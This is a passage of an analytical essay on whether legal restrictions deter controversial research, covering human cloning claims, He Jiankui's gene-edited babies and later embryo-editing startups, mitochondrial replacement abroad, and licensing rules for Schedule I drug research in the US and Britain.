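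The same calculation is strong evidence against Clonaid's claims. Boisselier said the company had made ten transfers in 2002, and it later claimed five births. At a 3% success rate, the probability of five or more births from ten transfers is about 1 in 185,000.

The would-be cloners replied that fertility clinics handled human embryos better than farm scientists handled sheep embryos, and that doctors could screen out the defective ones. But a National Research Council panel found in *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) that many of the defects came from the biology of cloning itself. The egg has to reset chemical marks that control which genes are active in the donor cell, and it often does so incompletely. Many of the resulting faults would show up only late in pregnancy or after birth, and the tests needed to find them earlier did not exist. The panel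 considered failures "all but certain" in any human attempt at that time.

Primates looked even harder to clone. In 2003 an American team reported that cloned monkey embryos failed to divide their chromosomes properly, and suggested that reproductive cloning in primates might be unachievable with existing methods. Others thought the obstacles were only technical, and they were right. A South Korean team's 2004 report of cloned human embryos was fraudulent, and its leader, Hwang Woo-suk, was later convicted of related crimes. But in 2013 scientists in Oregon cloned human embryos that developed far enough to yield stem cells.

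In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first primates cloned by the method that produced Dolly, two long-tailed macaques named Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. The donor cells came from a macaque fetus. Six of 21 surrogate mothers became pregnant, and two healthy infants were born. When the team used cells from an adult, 22 of 42 surrogates became pregnant, but only two infants were born and both soon died. The adult result matters more for human cloning, because most people who want a clone want a copy of someone already born.

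Later attempts to clone monkeys had better results. In 2019 the Shanghai institute announced five clones of a young gene-edited macaque. In 2024 Chinese scientists reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. They had given the cloned embryo the placenta-forming cells of an ordinary embryo, because many clones die from placental defects. The monkey, also cloned from fetal cells, was the only survivor from 11 embryos placed in seven surrogates.

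Biology is therefore nearly enough to explain why nobody produced a human clone in 2002, but it explains less about the years since 2018. If monkeys are a fair guide, a clinic with dozens of willing surrogates and no concern for miscarriages or dead infants might now succeed, so the biological obstacle is largely the expense and cruelty of trying.

Technical difficulty also doesn't explain why the announcements stopped, since Clonaid made its promises when it had only cow eggs in its laboratory. In *Human reproductive cloning*, the Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020) found it surprising that nobody had even declared an intention to clone a baby since cloned human embryos became possible. In an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project as *'A real mystery'* (2020), he argues that the law is not an obvious explanation either, because it had changed little in two decades and many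 countries had never banned cloning. He somewhat understates the legal change, since France and Canada both passed their bans in 2004, after the announcements, but a determined cloner could still have worked legally elsewhere.

### Few customers and fewer scientists

Boisselier said couples had sent her thousands of requests. Far fewer customers can be identified, and the Hunts are the only ones known to have paid for a laboratory. Most infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, with much better odds and no legal risk. A cloned child appeals mainly to people who insist on a genetic link that no other treatment can provide, or who hope to replace someone who has died. The Hunts had another baby while the project was under way, but in 2002 they were still looking for a scientist to help them.

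Scientists who wanted stem cells had no reason to attempt a birth either, and many later turned to reprogrammed adult cells.

Industrial and professional associations, including the American Medical Association and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, also opposed human cloning and had proposed voluntary moratoriums, but the National Research Council's panel did not expect one to hold. It compared cloning with recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, which biologists had agreed to pause before a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. That pause worked partly because the scientists most able to do the research supported it. Later guidelines worked partly because most American biologists depended on federal grants they could lose. Private fertility clinics had no such grants, so the panel thought that a ban would probably need substantial civil or criminal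 penalties to work.

Congress never passed that ban, and no human clone has appeared in the United States, which suggests that a federal criminal statute was not essential. This doesn't prove the panel wrong, because the FDA's threats, some state laws and the biological difficulty of cloning a human were still obstacles.

The Hunts had several hundred thousand dollars to spend and visited scientists in several states, but according to Mark Hunt, only Clonaid was prepared to attempt a clone from a dead person's cells. The other scientists were unwilling even though no federal criminal ban prevented them, which is limited evidence of professional restraint. Hunt did not record their reasons, which could have been ethical objections, fear for their reputations or disbelief that it would work.

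They might have lost their jobs, as Boisselier did. The industrial gas company Air Liquide dismissed her in 1997 after learning of her role in Clonaid, although she later won a claim for religious discrimination. In 2001 she gave up a teaching post at Hamilton College in New York State, a few months after her cloning work became widely known there.

### The people who never announced anything

These histories show that at least one group set up a secret laboratory to try to clone humans, and that people responded to legal obstacles by planning to work abroad. They don't show how many others the law deterred. An embryologist who considered cloning, consulted a lawyer and dropped the idea would have had no reason to tell anyone. Everyone in the known cases sought publicity, which for the Raelians was part of a religious mission. These people may have been unusually hard to deter, or may never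 have seriously intended to do the work.

The same bias affects the chance of being caught. Boisselier had described her project to Congress weeks before the inspectors arrived in Nitro. A discreet fertility clinic would have given them far fewer leads, and a cloned child would look like any child who closely resembles a parent. Only a DNA comparison would show that the child was a clone, and nobody would have a reason to ask for one. Javitt and Hudson allowed for this when they judged that the FDA had succeeded in deterring would-be cloners, "at least publicly".

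## Case histories: gene-edited embryos from 2018 to 2026

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, had been born the month before from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a procedure that his country's rules forbade. A third child followed. The three are still the only known children whose genes were edited before birth, according to WIRED's April 2026 report *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*.

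The case is more informative than the cloning cases because it shows that at least one team was able and willing to break the rule. It also led to the first imprisonment for such work, which divides the period into the years before and after.

### How He Jiankui hid the work

Chinese rules dating from 2003 allowed He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, to edit embryos in the laboratory but not to use them to start a pregnancy, although doing so was not a specific crime. He wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter human cells, and recruited eight couples in which the man was HIV-positive. This broke a second rule, which barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. The medical case for the edit was weak because clinics already had established ways to stop an infected father from passing on the virus.

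The team deceived almost everyone who might have stopped the trial. Prosecutors showed that it had forged an ethical review certificate, according to the trade publication GEN, citing the state news agency Xinhua. Investigators in Guangdong province found that other people had taken blood tests in place of the HIV-positive volunteers. Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu write in The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists* that He Jiankui paid each couple 280,000 yuan, about $40,000, to keep the trial confidential. The team added the trial to China's public register only in November 2018, after the twins were born.

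Quite a few people knew at least part of what He Jiankui was doing. An unpublished manuscript on the experiment listed ten authors, and he confided in several American scientists. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University heard of the plan in early 2018 and tried to talk him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy that April and wrote back to object. Neither is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities. He Jiankui had told Porteus that a hospital ethics board had approved the work, and there was no obvious office where a foreign scientist could report doubts.

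An ethics committee and colleagues should have been the visible deterrent here, but the committee's approval was a forgery and the colleagues kept quiet.

He Jiankui always meant to reveal the births himself. He had recorded videos announcing them, but *MIT Technology Review* broke the story hours earlier, after a reporter found the trial's registration. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, says in the podcast Distillations that He Jiankui expected applause and a Nobel Prize. If so, near-certain exposure did not deter him because he thought fame would protect him. He needed secrecy only until the babies were born. Recruitment began in 2017, which gave the authorities well over a year to discover the project, but they missed it. After the twins were born, the law could still punish He Jiankui, but it was too late to prevent the births, which was the law's purpose.

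### The trial and the sentences

A court in Shenzhen announced the verdict on 30 December 2019. It had closed the trial to the public, citing the privacy of the people involved, and all three defendants reportedly pleaded guilty. Lei and Qiu report that relatives, journalists and members of the public attended the sentencing. However, the court did not publish its reasoning, so nearly everything known about the trial comes from Xinhua.

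| Defendant | Part in the experiment | Prison sentence | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | Led the project | 3 years | 3 million yuan (about $430,000) |
| Zhang Renli | Injected the embryos, according to the manuscript | 2 years | 1 million yuan (about $143,000) |
| Qin Jinzhou | Embryologist, named as the applicant in the trial register | 18 months, suspended for two years | 500,000 yuan (about $72,000) |

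He Jiankui's fine was a hundred times the maximum for an institution under the assisted-reproduction rules. The health authorities also banned the three from working in assisted reproduction for life, and the science ministry banned them for life from applying for research funds. When Scientific American published *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* shortly after the verdict, the manuscript's seven other authors had faced no penalty.

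He Jiankui and his two co-defendants were charged with illegal medical practice under Article 336 of the Criminal Law. The court treated their gene-editing trial as medical activity, and none of them had a medical licence. The judges sentenced He Jiankui to three years, the most the article allows unless the offender has seriously harmed a patient's health.

The bioethicists Lei and Qiu welcomed the lifetime bans but called it "ridiculous" to reduce the scandal to practising medicine without a licence. The court had blamed the defendants for violating regulations and medical ethics and for applying an unproven technique to human reproduction. Lei and Qiu point out that none of this was illegal under China's civil or criminal law. They suspected the judges had listed these wrongs to fill a legal gap, and they praised the court for it. On their reading of Article 336, a licensed fertility doctor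 who had edited the same embryos would have committed no crime. The legislature closed the gap in 2021 by making it a specific offence to implant edited embryos.

Some Chinese scientists thought the sentences would deter others. Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, told Scientific American that they were "definitely a deterrent to similar misconduct in China". Lu You, an oncologist who had led the first trial of CRISPR-edited cells in a patient, said the case would have alerted him to the consequences of violations if he were new to the field. Both men were already working within the rules, so their reactions show only that law-abiding scientists understood the warning. Wei also worried that it might now be harder to get approval for lawful trials on adult cells, though he had not heard of any such case.

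### He Jiankui after prison

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and went back to genetics within months. He announced a laboratory in Beijing to develop gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, in patients already born. In February 2023 Hong Kong granted him a visa for skilled workers and then cancelled it, because officials suspected he had made false statements in his application. Later that year a private university in Wuhan hired him to run an institute of genetic medicine.

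In June 2023 he also proposed testing a mutation that may protect against Alzheimer's disease, first in mouse embryos and then in human embryos too abnormal to develop into a baby. The proposal ruled out any pregnancy. In 2024 he told the Japanese newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* that he had resumed embryo-editing research, using discarded embryos, and would obey domestic and international rules.

Punishment seems to have changed what He Jiankui is willing to do, or at least to announce, but not his interest in embryo editing. His prison sentence is only one possible reason. The specific crime China created in 2021 now applies to him, lifetime bans keep him out of fertility clinics, and Chinese officials have good reason to watch him. His online persona is poor evidence of his views, because the Canadian entrepreneur Cathy Tie ran his X account for a time and contributed some of its boasts about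 editing embryos and going to prison, according to Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

Tie said in May 2025 that she had married He Jiankui and that China would not let her enter or him leave. She later explained that they had never legally married, and the couple separated that July. By then he had named a new company, Cathy Medicine, after her. If her account of the travel restriction is right, China has stopped a known offender from taking his skills to a country with weaker rules, which few bans on research attempt to do.

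### A Russian plan that needed permission

Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist at a large state fertility centre in Moscow, was the first scientist to say openly that he wanted to follow He Jiankui. In June 2019, before the Chinese verdict, he told *Nature* that he was considering implanting embryos with a disabled CCR5 gene in HIV-positive women whose drugs worked poorly, and that he hoped to begin within the year. These women were more likely to infect a child than the fathers in Shenzhen were, so Rebrikov argued that his plan had the stronger medical case.

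Rebrikov soon turned to inherited deafness. In some deaf couples, both partners carry only faulty copies of the GJB2 gene, so every child they conceive will be deaf too. He found several such couples and began practising gene editing on eggs from women without the mutation. One couple who had considered taking part decided to wait.

Russian law was unclear on whether a clinic could implant an edited embryo. Rebrikov said he would not go ahead without official approval. In October 2019 the health ministry called clinical use premature, and no pregnancy followed.

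Nothing suggests that fear of prison did much to stop Rebrikov. He worked in a state institution, asked publicly for permission and stopped when he did not get it. He had a career to protect, so an official's disapproval was enough to deter him. A determined person with a private clinic might have taken the same unclear law as permission to go ahead.

### Mitochondrial replacement in Mexico and Britain

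Mitochondrial replacement, another way of changing the DNA that children inherit, has already moved across borders. Some women carry faults in their mitochondrial DNA that can kill a child in its first years. To avoid passing on these faults, a scientist moves the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg whose nuclear DNA has been removed. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents and its mitochondria from the donor, so newspapers call the technique "three-person IVF". It doesn't edit any DNA sequence, but a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

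The first child from this method was a boy born in April 2016. His parents were Jordanian and had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disorder of the nervous system. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, led the team that assembled the embryo there and sent it to Mexico, where a doctor placed it in the mother. Zhang said openly that he had chosen Mexico because it had no rules on the technique.

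This is a confirmed case of displacement. The same doctor treated the same patients, and only the step that would have drawn FDA scrutiny moved abroad. Judging by the date of the birth, the transfer took place in the summer of 2015, some months before Congress adopted the budget clause that stops the FDA from considering such applications. Zhang could still have applied to run a trial then, but by going abroad he avoided a slow and uncertain review.

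In August 2017, the FDA told Zhang in a letter that the procedure could not legally take place in the United States, that exporting such embryos was also not permitted, and that his company should stop marketing the technique. No prosecution followed. A geneticist interviewed for the Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A* cites the Mexican case as a reason to think that "you cannot fully close the door" on such methods.

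Britain instead made an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, under regulations that Parliament approved in 2015. The fertility regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and then considered each patient separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies, most of whom had little or none of the faulty DNA.

The British route was slow, and the boy born after the transfer in Mexico was nine years old when Newcastle published its results. But the Newcastle clinic is following the health of the children born through its treatment, while Zhang's patients declined further testing of their son unless he had a medical need for it. Because the work was displaced to Mexico, the rest of the world lost much of what it could have learned from the first case.

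The trade has since grown. Clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer three-person IVF to foreign patients, according to a STAT investigation that Emma McDonald Kennedy described in November 2026 for the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing. Doctors have also promoted it to people with ordinary infertility, without evidence that it helps them. American policy has therefore kept the procedure out of American clinics, but patients who can afford to travel can still get it.

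An edited embryo could travel in the same way, since clinics routinely freeze and ship embryos. The main difference is that fewer places would accept it. Many countries that never considered mitochondrial replacement have a rule against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and after 2018 any clinic would expect bad publicity.

### The embryo-editing startups

For some years after He's conviction, hardly anyone proposed making another edited child. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who edited embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, said he saw no sign in six years that anyone wanted to take the work into clinics, until several companies became publicly known in 2025. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) includes his account and describes a three-day meeting in Berkeley, California, in June 2025. About 100 people attended, including scientists, investors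 and would-be parents, and some wanted to make children more intelligent as well as healthier.

Preventive, in San Francisco, is the best-funded of the new companies. WIRED puts its funding at $30 million, from backers including Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington, a CRISPR scientist, once estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported that executives had spoken privately of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. The company had also been looking for places that allow embryo editing, reportedly including the United Arab Emirates.

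Preventive denies that it plans a pregnancy and describes its work as research into whether editing is safe. The reports of a couple rest on unnamed sources, so the denial deserves some weight. The search abroad is harder to explain as pure research, because a privately funded laboratory in California can already edit embryos in a dish. Whatever its aim, the company has years of such laboratory work to do first. Henry Greely told KTVU (*Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, 2025) that the company would need to edit many embryos and see how well they grew for 14 days or longer.

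Cathy Tie founded the second company, Manhattan Genomics (originally Manhattan Project), with Eriona Hysolli, a geneticist who had worked on reviving extinct animals. Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted it to be "the company that does this in the light". The company operated for about four months. Hysolli told WIRED that the founders had parted over a second entity of the same name in the Cayman Islands, which Tie governed separately. Tie replied that Hysolli had known of it from the start. By both accounts, the quarrel was about control. The Cayman entity does not show that the company was preparing to offer treatment offshore, because startups often register there for tax reasons.

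In March 2026 Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, in New York. She hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement in the United States if legislators authorise it, and edited embryos later. She proposes to get around the federal restrictions by using several states' "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use treatments that the FDA has not approved. This looks doubtful, because a state cannot lift a federal requirement and legislators wrote these laws for sick people, not embryos. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that by September 2026 the company was testing its repair technique on cells.

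The third company, Bootstrap Bio in California, began around the start of 2024 and aimed to prevent inherited disease and perhaps to enhance desirable traits, according to Alexander and Swetlitz (2025), in *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push*. It stopped work in late 2025. Its chief executive, Chase Denecke, told WIRED that it had promising laboratory results but had run out of money.

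Federal officers had arrested Bootstrap's chief science officer that August on a charge of attempted sex trafficking of a child, which was unrelated to embryo editing. *Chinese National Arrested for Attempted Sex Trafficking of a Child* (2025), an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, describes an undercover operation against people seeking to buy sex and does not mention genetics or the company. The charge remains an allegation, as he has not yet stood trial. Denecke said that he learned of the charge only after the company had ceased active operations.

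Neither closure resulted directly from a law, but the law may well have contributed to Bootstrap's shortage of money. A company that cannot lawfully sell its product in the United States has to persuade investors that Congress will relent or that customers will travel. If an investor declines for that reason, the law has deterred them, even though the company's records will show only a failed funding round. Investors also had plenty of other reasons to decline, including the unproven technique and the bad publicity.

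Private rules are another obstacle. The Broad Institute, a Massachusetts research centre that controls important CRISPR patents, told Undark that its written licences forbid any use for human germline modification. Universities can do internal research without a written licence, but a company selling edited embryos could face a patent suit. The Center for Genetics and Society reports in *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* that three scientific and industry organisations for cell and gene therapy have also called for a ten-year worldwide ban on heritable editing. Much of the biotechnology industry therefore wants no involvement with these startups.

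The medical market is also tiny. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing adds an option only when every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that such cases account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. India might have as many as 200 couples certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa possibly thousands certain to pass on sickle-cell disease, but few of them could pay American prices.

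Max Berry, a biologist who spoke at the Berkeley meeting, concluded that germline modification is commercially useful only for enhancement. Parents who want taller or cleverer children far outnumber those with no healthy embryos. Experts doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes, but clinics can sell the treatment even if it doesn't work.

### The embryos edited in New York

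While the startups were raising money, a team led by the Columbia University geneticist Dieter Egli made the more important advance. In mid-2026 it reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage with a technique called base editing. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and faulty repair can delete stretches of DNA or even cause the loss of a whole chromosome. Base editing changes one DNA letter to another without cutting both strands. The team altered two sites in the genome to see whether this would avoid the damage of earlier attempts. It did not try to correct a disease, and it implanted none of the embryos.

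The experiment was legal because neither federal law nor New York law forbids editing an embryo that stays in the laboratory. Since 1996 the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, a budget clause separate from the FDA's, has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, so such work needs other funds. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for would-be parents, supported the research. In Canada the same experiment could have brought a prison sentence of up to ten years.

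Alexis Komor, who helped invent base editing, said the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement". *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that she feared the work would lead to enhancement. Any such agreement was a loose one, since scientists in Oregon had edited human embryos in 2017 and Egli's own group had published on the subject in 2020.

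The experiment makes an edited child somewhat more feasible, but editing tools still have a serious problem. They often change only some of an embryo's cells, or change different cells in different ways. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may show no errors even if the rest have them. In a joint 2020 report, the American science and medicine academies and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a test that could check every cell before a pregnancy. Mikhalchenko, who now works for a company himself, believes that the right team could solve the problem within a few years at great expense.

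### Eight years without another confirmed birth

On one reading of this history, the restrictions have worked. Scientists published the first experiment on edited human embryos in April 2015, and the twins were born three and a half years later. If one new team had continued to produce children every three and a half years on average, the chance of none doing so in the next eight years would be e^(−8/3.5), or about 10%. That would suggest something changed after 2018.

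However, one event is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the true rate was one team every ten years, the chance of eight years without a new case was about 45%, so the gap needs no special explanation. Even if the rate did fall, criminal law may not have been the cause. He Jiankui lost his job and reputation months before he was imprisoned, and scientists around the world condemned him. Research published in 2020 showed that CRISPR did more damage in embryos than many had thought. Any of these could have deterred imitators, even in a country with no criminal penalty.

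Some people are openly preparing to create the next gene-edited baby, which supports the opposite reading, that another birth is only a matter of time. They are more credible than the would-be cloners of 2001. Several have trained in leading laboratories, and Preventive has raised many times what Clonaid's backer spent in Nitro. But Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have closed, and none of the companies has announced a pregnancy or said it would start one illegally in the United States. Their founders talk about doing laboratory research, changing the law, or going where the law is different.

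That behaviour suggests that the American restriction, although not a criminal ban, constrains companies that operate openly, but mostly by delaying them. They can lawfully improve the technique while they wait, so they will have little left to do once a legislature lifts the restriction or a foreign clinic agrees to implant the embryos. A criminal ban on implantation alone, like China's or Britain's, would leave them just as free to prepare.

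Births may also go unconfirmed because nobody announces them. He Jiankui wanted fame, and a startup needs to advertise its successes to attract customers, but a wealthy couple who paid a discreet clinic abroad would have neither motive. As with a clone, exposing the case would require comparing the child's DNA with the parents', because a well-made edit can copy a variant that many people carry naturally.

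## Case histories: drug research with a licence and without one

Unlike Germany's ban on cloning human embryos, US drug law lets scientists get permission for otherwise criminal acts, such as giving people LSD. Producing, dispensing or possessing a Schedule I drug outside a federally approved study is a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). In August 2026 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) put three compounds related to the kratom plant into Schedule I. Its order, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), lists "engage in research" among the activities subject to criminal sanctions. The maximum prison sentence is one year for a first offence of possession, such as a chemist keeping an unregistered vial, and 20 years for distribution, such as a therapist giving a client a dose.

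Since the 1960s, some people have done drug research through the licensing system while others have done similar work in secret. Drug science therefore offers much better evidence about underground work than cloning or embryo editing does.

### Applying for a Schedule I drug

Suppose a psychiatrist at an American university wants to test psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, on people with depression. The university's ethics board has to approve the trial, and the FDA has 30 days to object. Any experimental drug needs both reviews, but psilocybin's Schedule I status adds several more steps.

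In many states the psychiatrist needs a state permit as well as federal permission, according to BrainFutures' *HALT Fentanyl FAQ* (2026), a guide from a mental health nonprofit. A California state panel reviews research on Schedule I drugs. It stopped meeting in 2023 over fears that open-meeting rules would expose applicants' trade secrets, and dozens of studies waited until the legislature changed the rules in 2024.

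The researcher sends the federal application to the DEA with a protocol that states the study's purpose, the amount of the drug and the security arrangements. The health department judges the protocol's scientific merit and the researcher's competence. The DEA considers whether the drug might be diverted from the laboratory to the illegal market. Its local agents usually visit to check the locked cabinet or safe and ask who will have access to it.

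A registered psychiatrist still has to find the drug. Only a registered manufacturer can supply it, on a special order form, and the DEA limits how much of each drug the country may produce each year. The 2026 quota for LSD is 1,200 grams. Importing a drug requires a separate permit. The University of Mississippi was the only lawful American source of marijuana from 1968 until 2021. Obtaining the drug can be the hardest step. In the late 1980s the psychiatrist Rick Strassman needed about two years to get approval to give volunteers DMT, a short-acting psychedelic, largely because he struggled to find a source pure enough for the FDA.

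*Reforming Outdated Barriers to Research on Mental Health and Addiction Treatment* (McQuillan and Glastra, 2025) reports that, as of 2019, the DEA took an average of 105 days to register an applicant. It adds that each study site needed a separate licence, each staff member needed an individual registration, and anyone making even a small amount of the drug needed another approval. The DEA has charged researchers only about $300 a year since 2020, so most of the cost is staff time, secure storage and the drug itself. Nora Volkow, who directed the federal institute that funds most American research on drug abuse, said in 2021 that even she hesitated to study Schedule I drugs because of the delay and expense.

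The British system was slower and charged more. Nutt's *Illegal Drugs Laws* (2015) gives figures from his team's work on psilocybin, LSD and cannabis.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get permission | 105 days on average from application to DEA registration (2019) | About a year (2015) |
| Direct cost | About $300 a year, plus storage and staff time | About £5,000, of which £3,000 is for the licence and £2,000 for extra security, police checks and similar requirements |
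| Places that can hold the drug | Each site needed its own registration before 2025 | Four hospitals out of many hundreds held a licence |
| Supply from abroad | Import permit | A separate licence for each drug, valid for eight weeks |

Nutt needed a licence to import even placebo cannabis, because British officials counted it as a Schedule 1 drug. The eight-week limit on import licences repeatedly delayed his team. Two licences expired before the university and the supplier had finished their paperwork, and the team had a third licence but was still waiting for the placebo.

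Nutt estimates that the rules add several years to a study and multiply its cost by about ten. This is one experienced group's impression, not an audit, and he is a campaigner. Ministers removed him as chairman of their drug advisory council in 2009 after he publicly criticised their policy on cannabis and ecstasy. But his comparison with heroin is hard to dismiss. Heroin is more dangerous than cannabis and more attractive to thieves, yet every British hospital can hold it because it is in Schedule 2. The extra burden on cannabis research therefore came from its schedule, not from the danger of keeping it in a hospital.

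He also reports finding no case of drugs in the two strictest schedules being diverted from a research laboratory. That could mean the precautions are unnecessary or that they work. The record for Schedule 2 drugs points towards their being unnecessary, since laboratories hold these drugs under lighter rules and he found no diversion of them either.

### Reforms from 2022 to 2026

Congress first eased the rules for marijuana research. The Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, which President Biden signed in December 2022, gave the DEA 60 days to approve a complete application or ask for more information. It also made it easier to amend an approved protocol and required the government to check that researchers had an adequate supply of marijuana. The Act did not change the rules for research on psilocybin, MDMA or LSD.

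The HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025 went further, although its main purpose was to put a large class of chemicals related to fentanyl permanently into Schedule I. Its simpler registration process applies to research on any Schedule I drug, according to Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025), a law firm's guide. The table lists the main changes, based on the text of the U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025).

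| Situation | Rule under the 2025 Act |
|---|---|
| The researcher already has a Schedule I or II research registration | The study may start 30 days after the researcher notifies the government |
| The researcher has no such registration | The government must register the applicant within 45 days or begin formal proceedings to refuse |
| Colleagues at the same institution | They may work under one person's registration, and that person answers for what they do |
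| Several sites | One registration covers sites in the same city or county that belong to the same institution |
| A second drug in the same or a less restrictive schedule | No new inspection required |
| Making small amounts for the study | No manufacturing registration required, except that nobody may grow marijuana this way |
| A drug under study enters Schedule I | Work may continue if the researcher already has a Schedule I registration and applies within 90 days |

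The first two rows apply only to research that the FDA has cleared for human testing, or that the health, defence or veterans' departments conduct or fund. A privately funded chemist working with cells or rats still needs the ordinary registration. The rule on multiple sites will do less to make large clinical trials more feasible than McQuillan and Glastra expect, because such trials usually recruit patients in several cities through several hospitals, and the Act requires a separate registration for each.

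A year after the Act passed, researchers were having trouble using it. Congress had told the Attorney General to issue interim rules by 16 January 2026. According to *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026), by Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), none had appeared by mid-July, and SSDP members who tried to use the notice procedure received no help. SSDP is a campaign group that opposed the Act's criminal provisions but lobbied for its research sections. BrainFutures describes the notice procedure as though researchers can already rely on it, and the statute seems to support that reading. But a university lawyer may be unwilling to let a study begin when the government hasn't answered the researcher's notice, because if they have misread the Act, the researcher would be committing a crime by possessing the drug. Even a small risk of prosecution can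 therefore prevent cautious people from getting much of a reform's benefit.

Meanwhile, the DEA moved to place more compounds under the strictest controls. In August 2026 it used its emergency powers to put the experimental opioid SR-17018 into Schedule I. SSDP's *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026) warned that this could obstruct work on a compound that came out of publicly funded research into safer painkillers. In September the agency proposed the same for five tryptamines, a family of compounds that includes psilocybin, as Psychedelics Today's *Weekly Psychedelic Policy Briefing* (2026) reported. One of the five is connected with a drug that the FDA has designated a breakthrough therapy for postpartum depression, according to SSDP's *DEA Schedule I Proposal Would Criminalize Compound With Breakthrough Therapy Status* (2026). The 2025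 Act should let some laboratories keep working through such changes, but only those that already have a Schedule I registration.

Nutt describes a project that lacked that protection. His group was developing chemical relatives of MDMA to treat involuntary movements in Parkinson's disease. Shops began selling similar compounds to recreational users, and Parliament responded with a ban broad enough to cover the group's compounds. The project stopped because some of the laboratories involved couldn't afford Schedule 1 licences.

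Rescheduling a drug would remove most of these obstacles, but it seldom happens. Law professor Robert Mikos counts only one Schedule I drug that met the DEA's test of accepted medical use in 50 years, according to Vanderbilt Law's *While Marijuana Will Soon be Rescheduled, the Federal Government's Drug Scheduling System*. The drug is Epidiolex, a cannabis-based medicine for epilepsy. The count seems to leave out Marinol, a capsule of synthetic THC that the DEA moved to Schedule II in 1986.

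In April 2026 the government moved some marijuana to Schedule III. The final rule, also entitled *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), covers FDA-approved medicines and marijuana held under a state medical licence. The Justice Department promised stronger medical research in the headline of its announcement, but the law firm Hogan Lovells concludes in *Federal marijuana rescheduling arrives* (2026) that the rule leaves companies and sponsors developing cannabis medicines about where they were. Bulk marijuana and its extracts remain in Schedule I for research, with the same protocols, storage rules and quotas. Scientists may now buy from a state-licensed supplier, though it is unclear how much this will help a large study.

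A wider move to Schedule III was still undecided in early December 2026. The health department recommended it in 2023, but hearings planned for January 2025 never took place. NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) reports that new hearings were held in the summer of 2026 and that only opponents of the change took part. The DEA's page of case documents, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026), lists 11 days of transcripts. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that both sides had filed their last briefs by 6 November. The judge had not yet issued a recommendation.

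Psychedelics got help from the president instead. Executive Order 14401, set out in the White House's *Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness* (2026), directs the FDA to give promising psychedelic drugs priority vouchers. It also directs the Attorney General to review products containing a Schedule I substance once they have completed late-stage trials, so that rescheduling can quickly follow approval. The order moved no drug out of Schedule I, but it has affected supply. In November 2026 the DEA proposed raising the year's psilocybin quota from 50,000 to 60,000 grams, citing manufacturers' growing interest in clinical trials, according to Psychedelics Today's *Psychedelic News Briefing* (2026). It also proposed raising the quota for ibogaine, a psychedelic from a West African shrub, from 210 grams in 2026 to 12,002 in 2027.

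Quotas measure planned production rather than finished research, but a 57-fold increase suggests that manufacturers expect a real change. It also shows that a government can ease a licensing regime considerably without repealing any criminal law. *States Should Start Planning Now For FDA Approval Of Psychedelics* (Angell, 2026) describes a report in which a federal health agency acknowledges that Schedule I status had hampered studies for decades.

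### Leo Zeff and the hidden therapists

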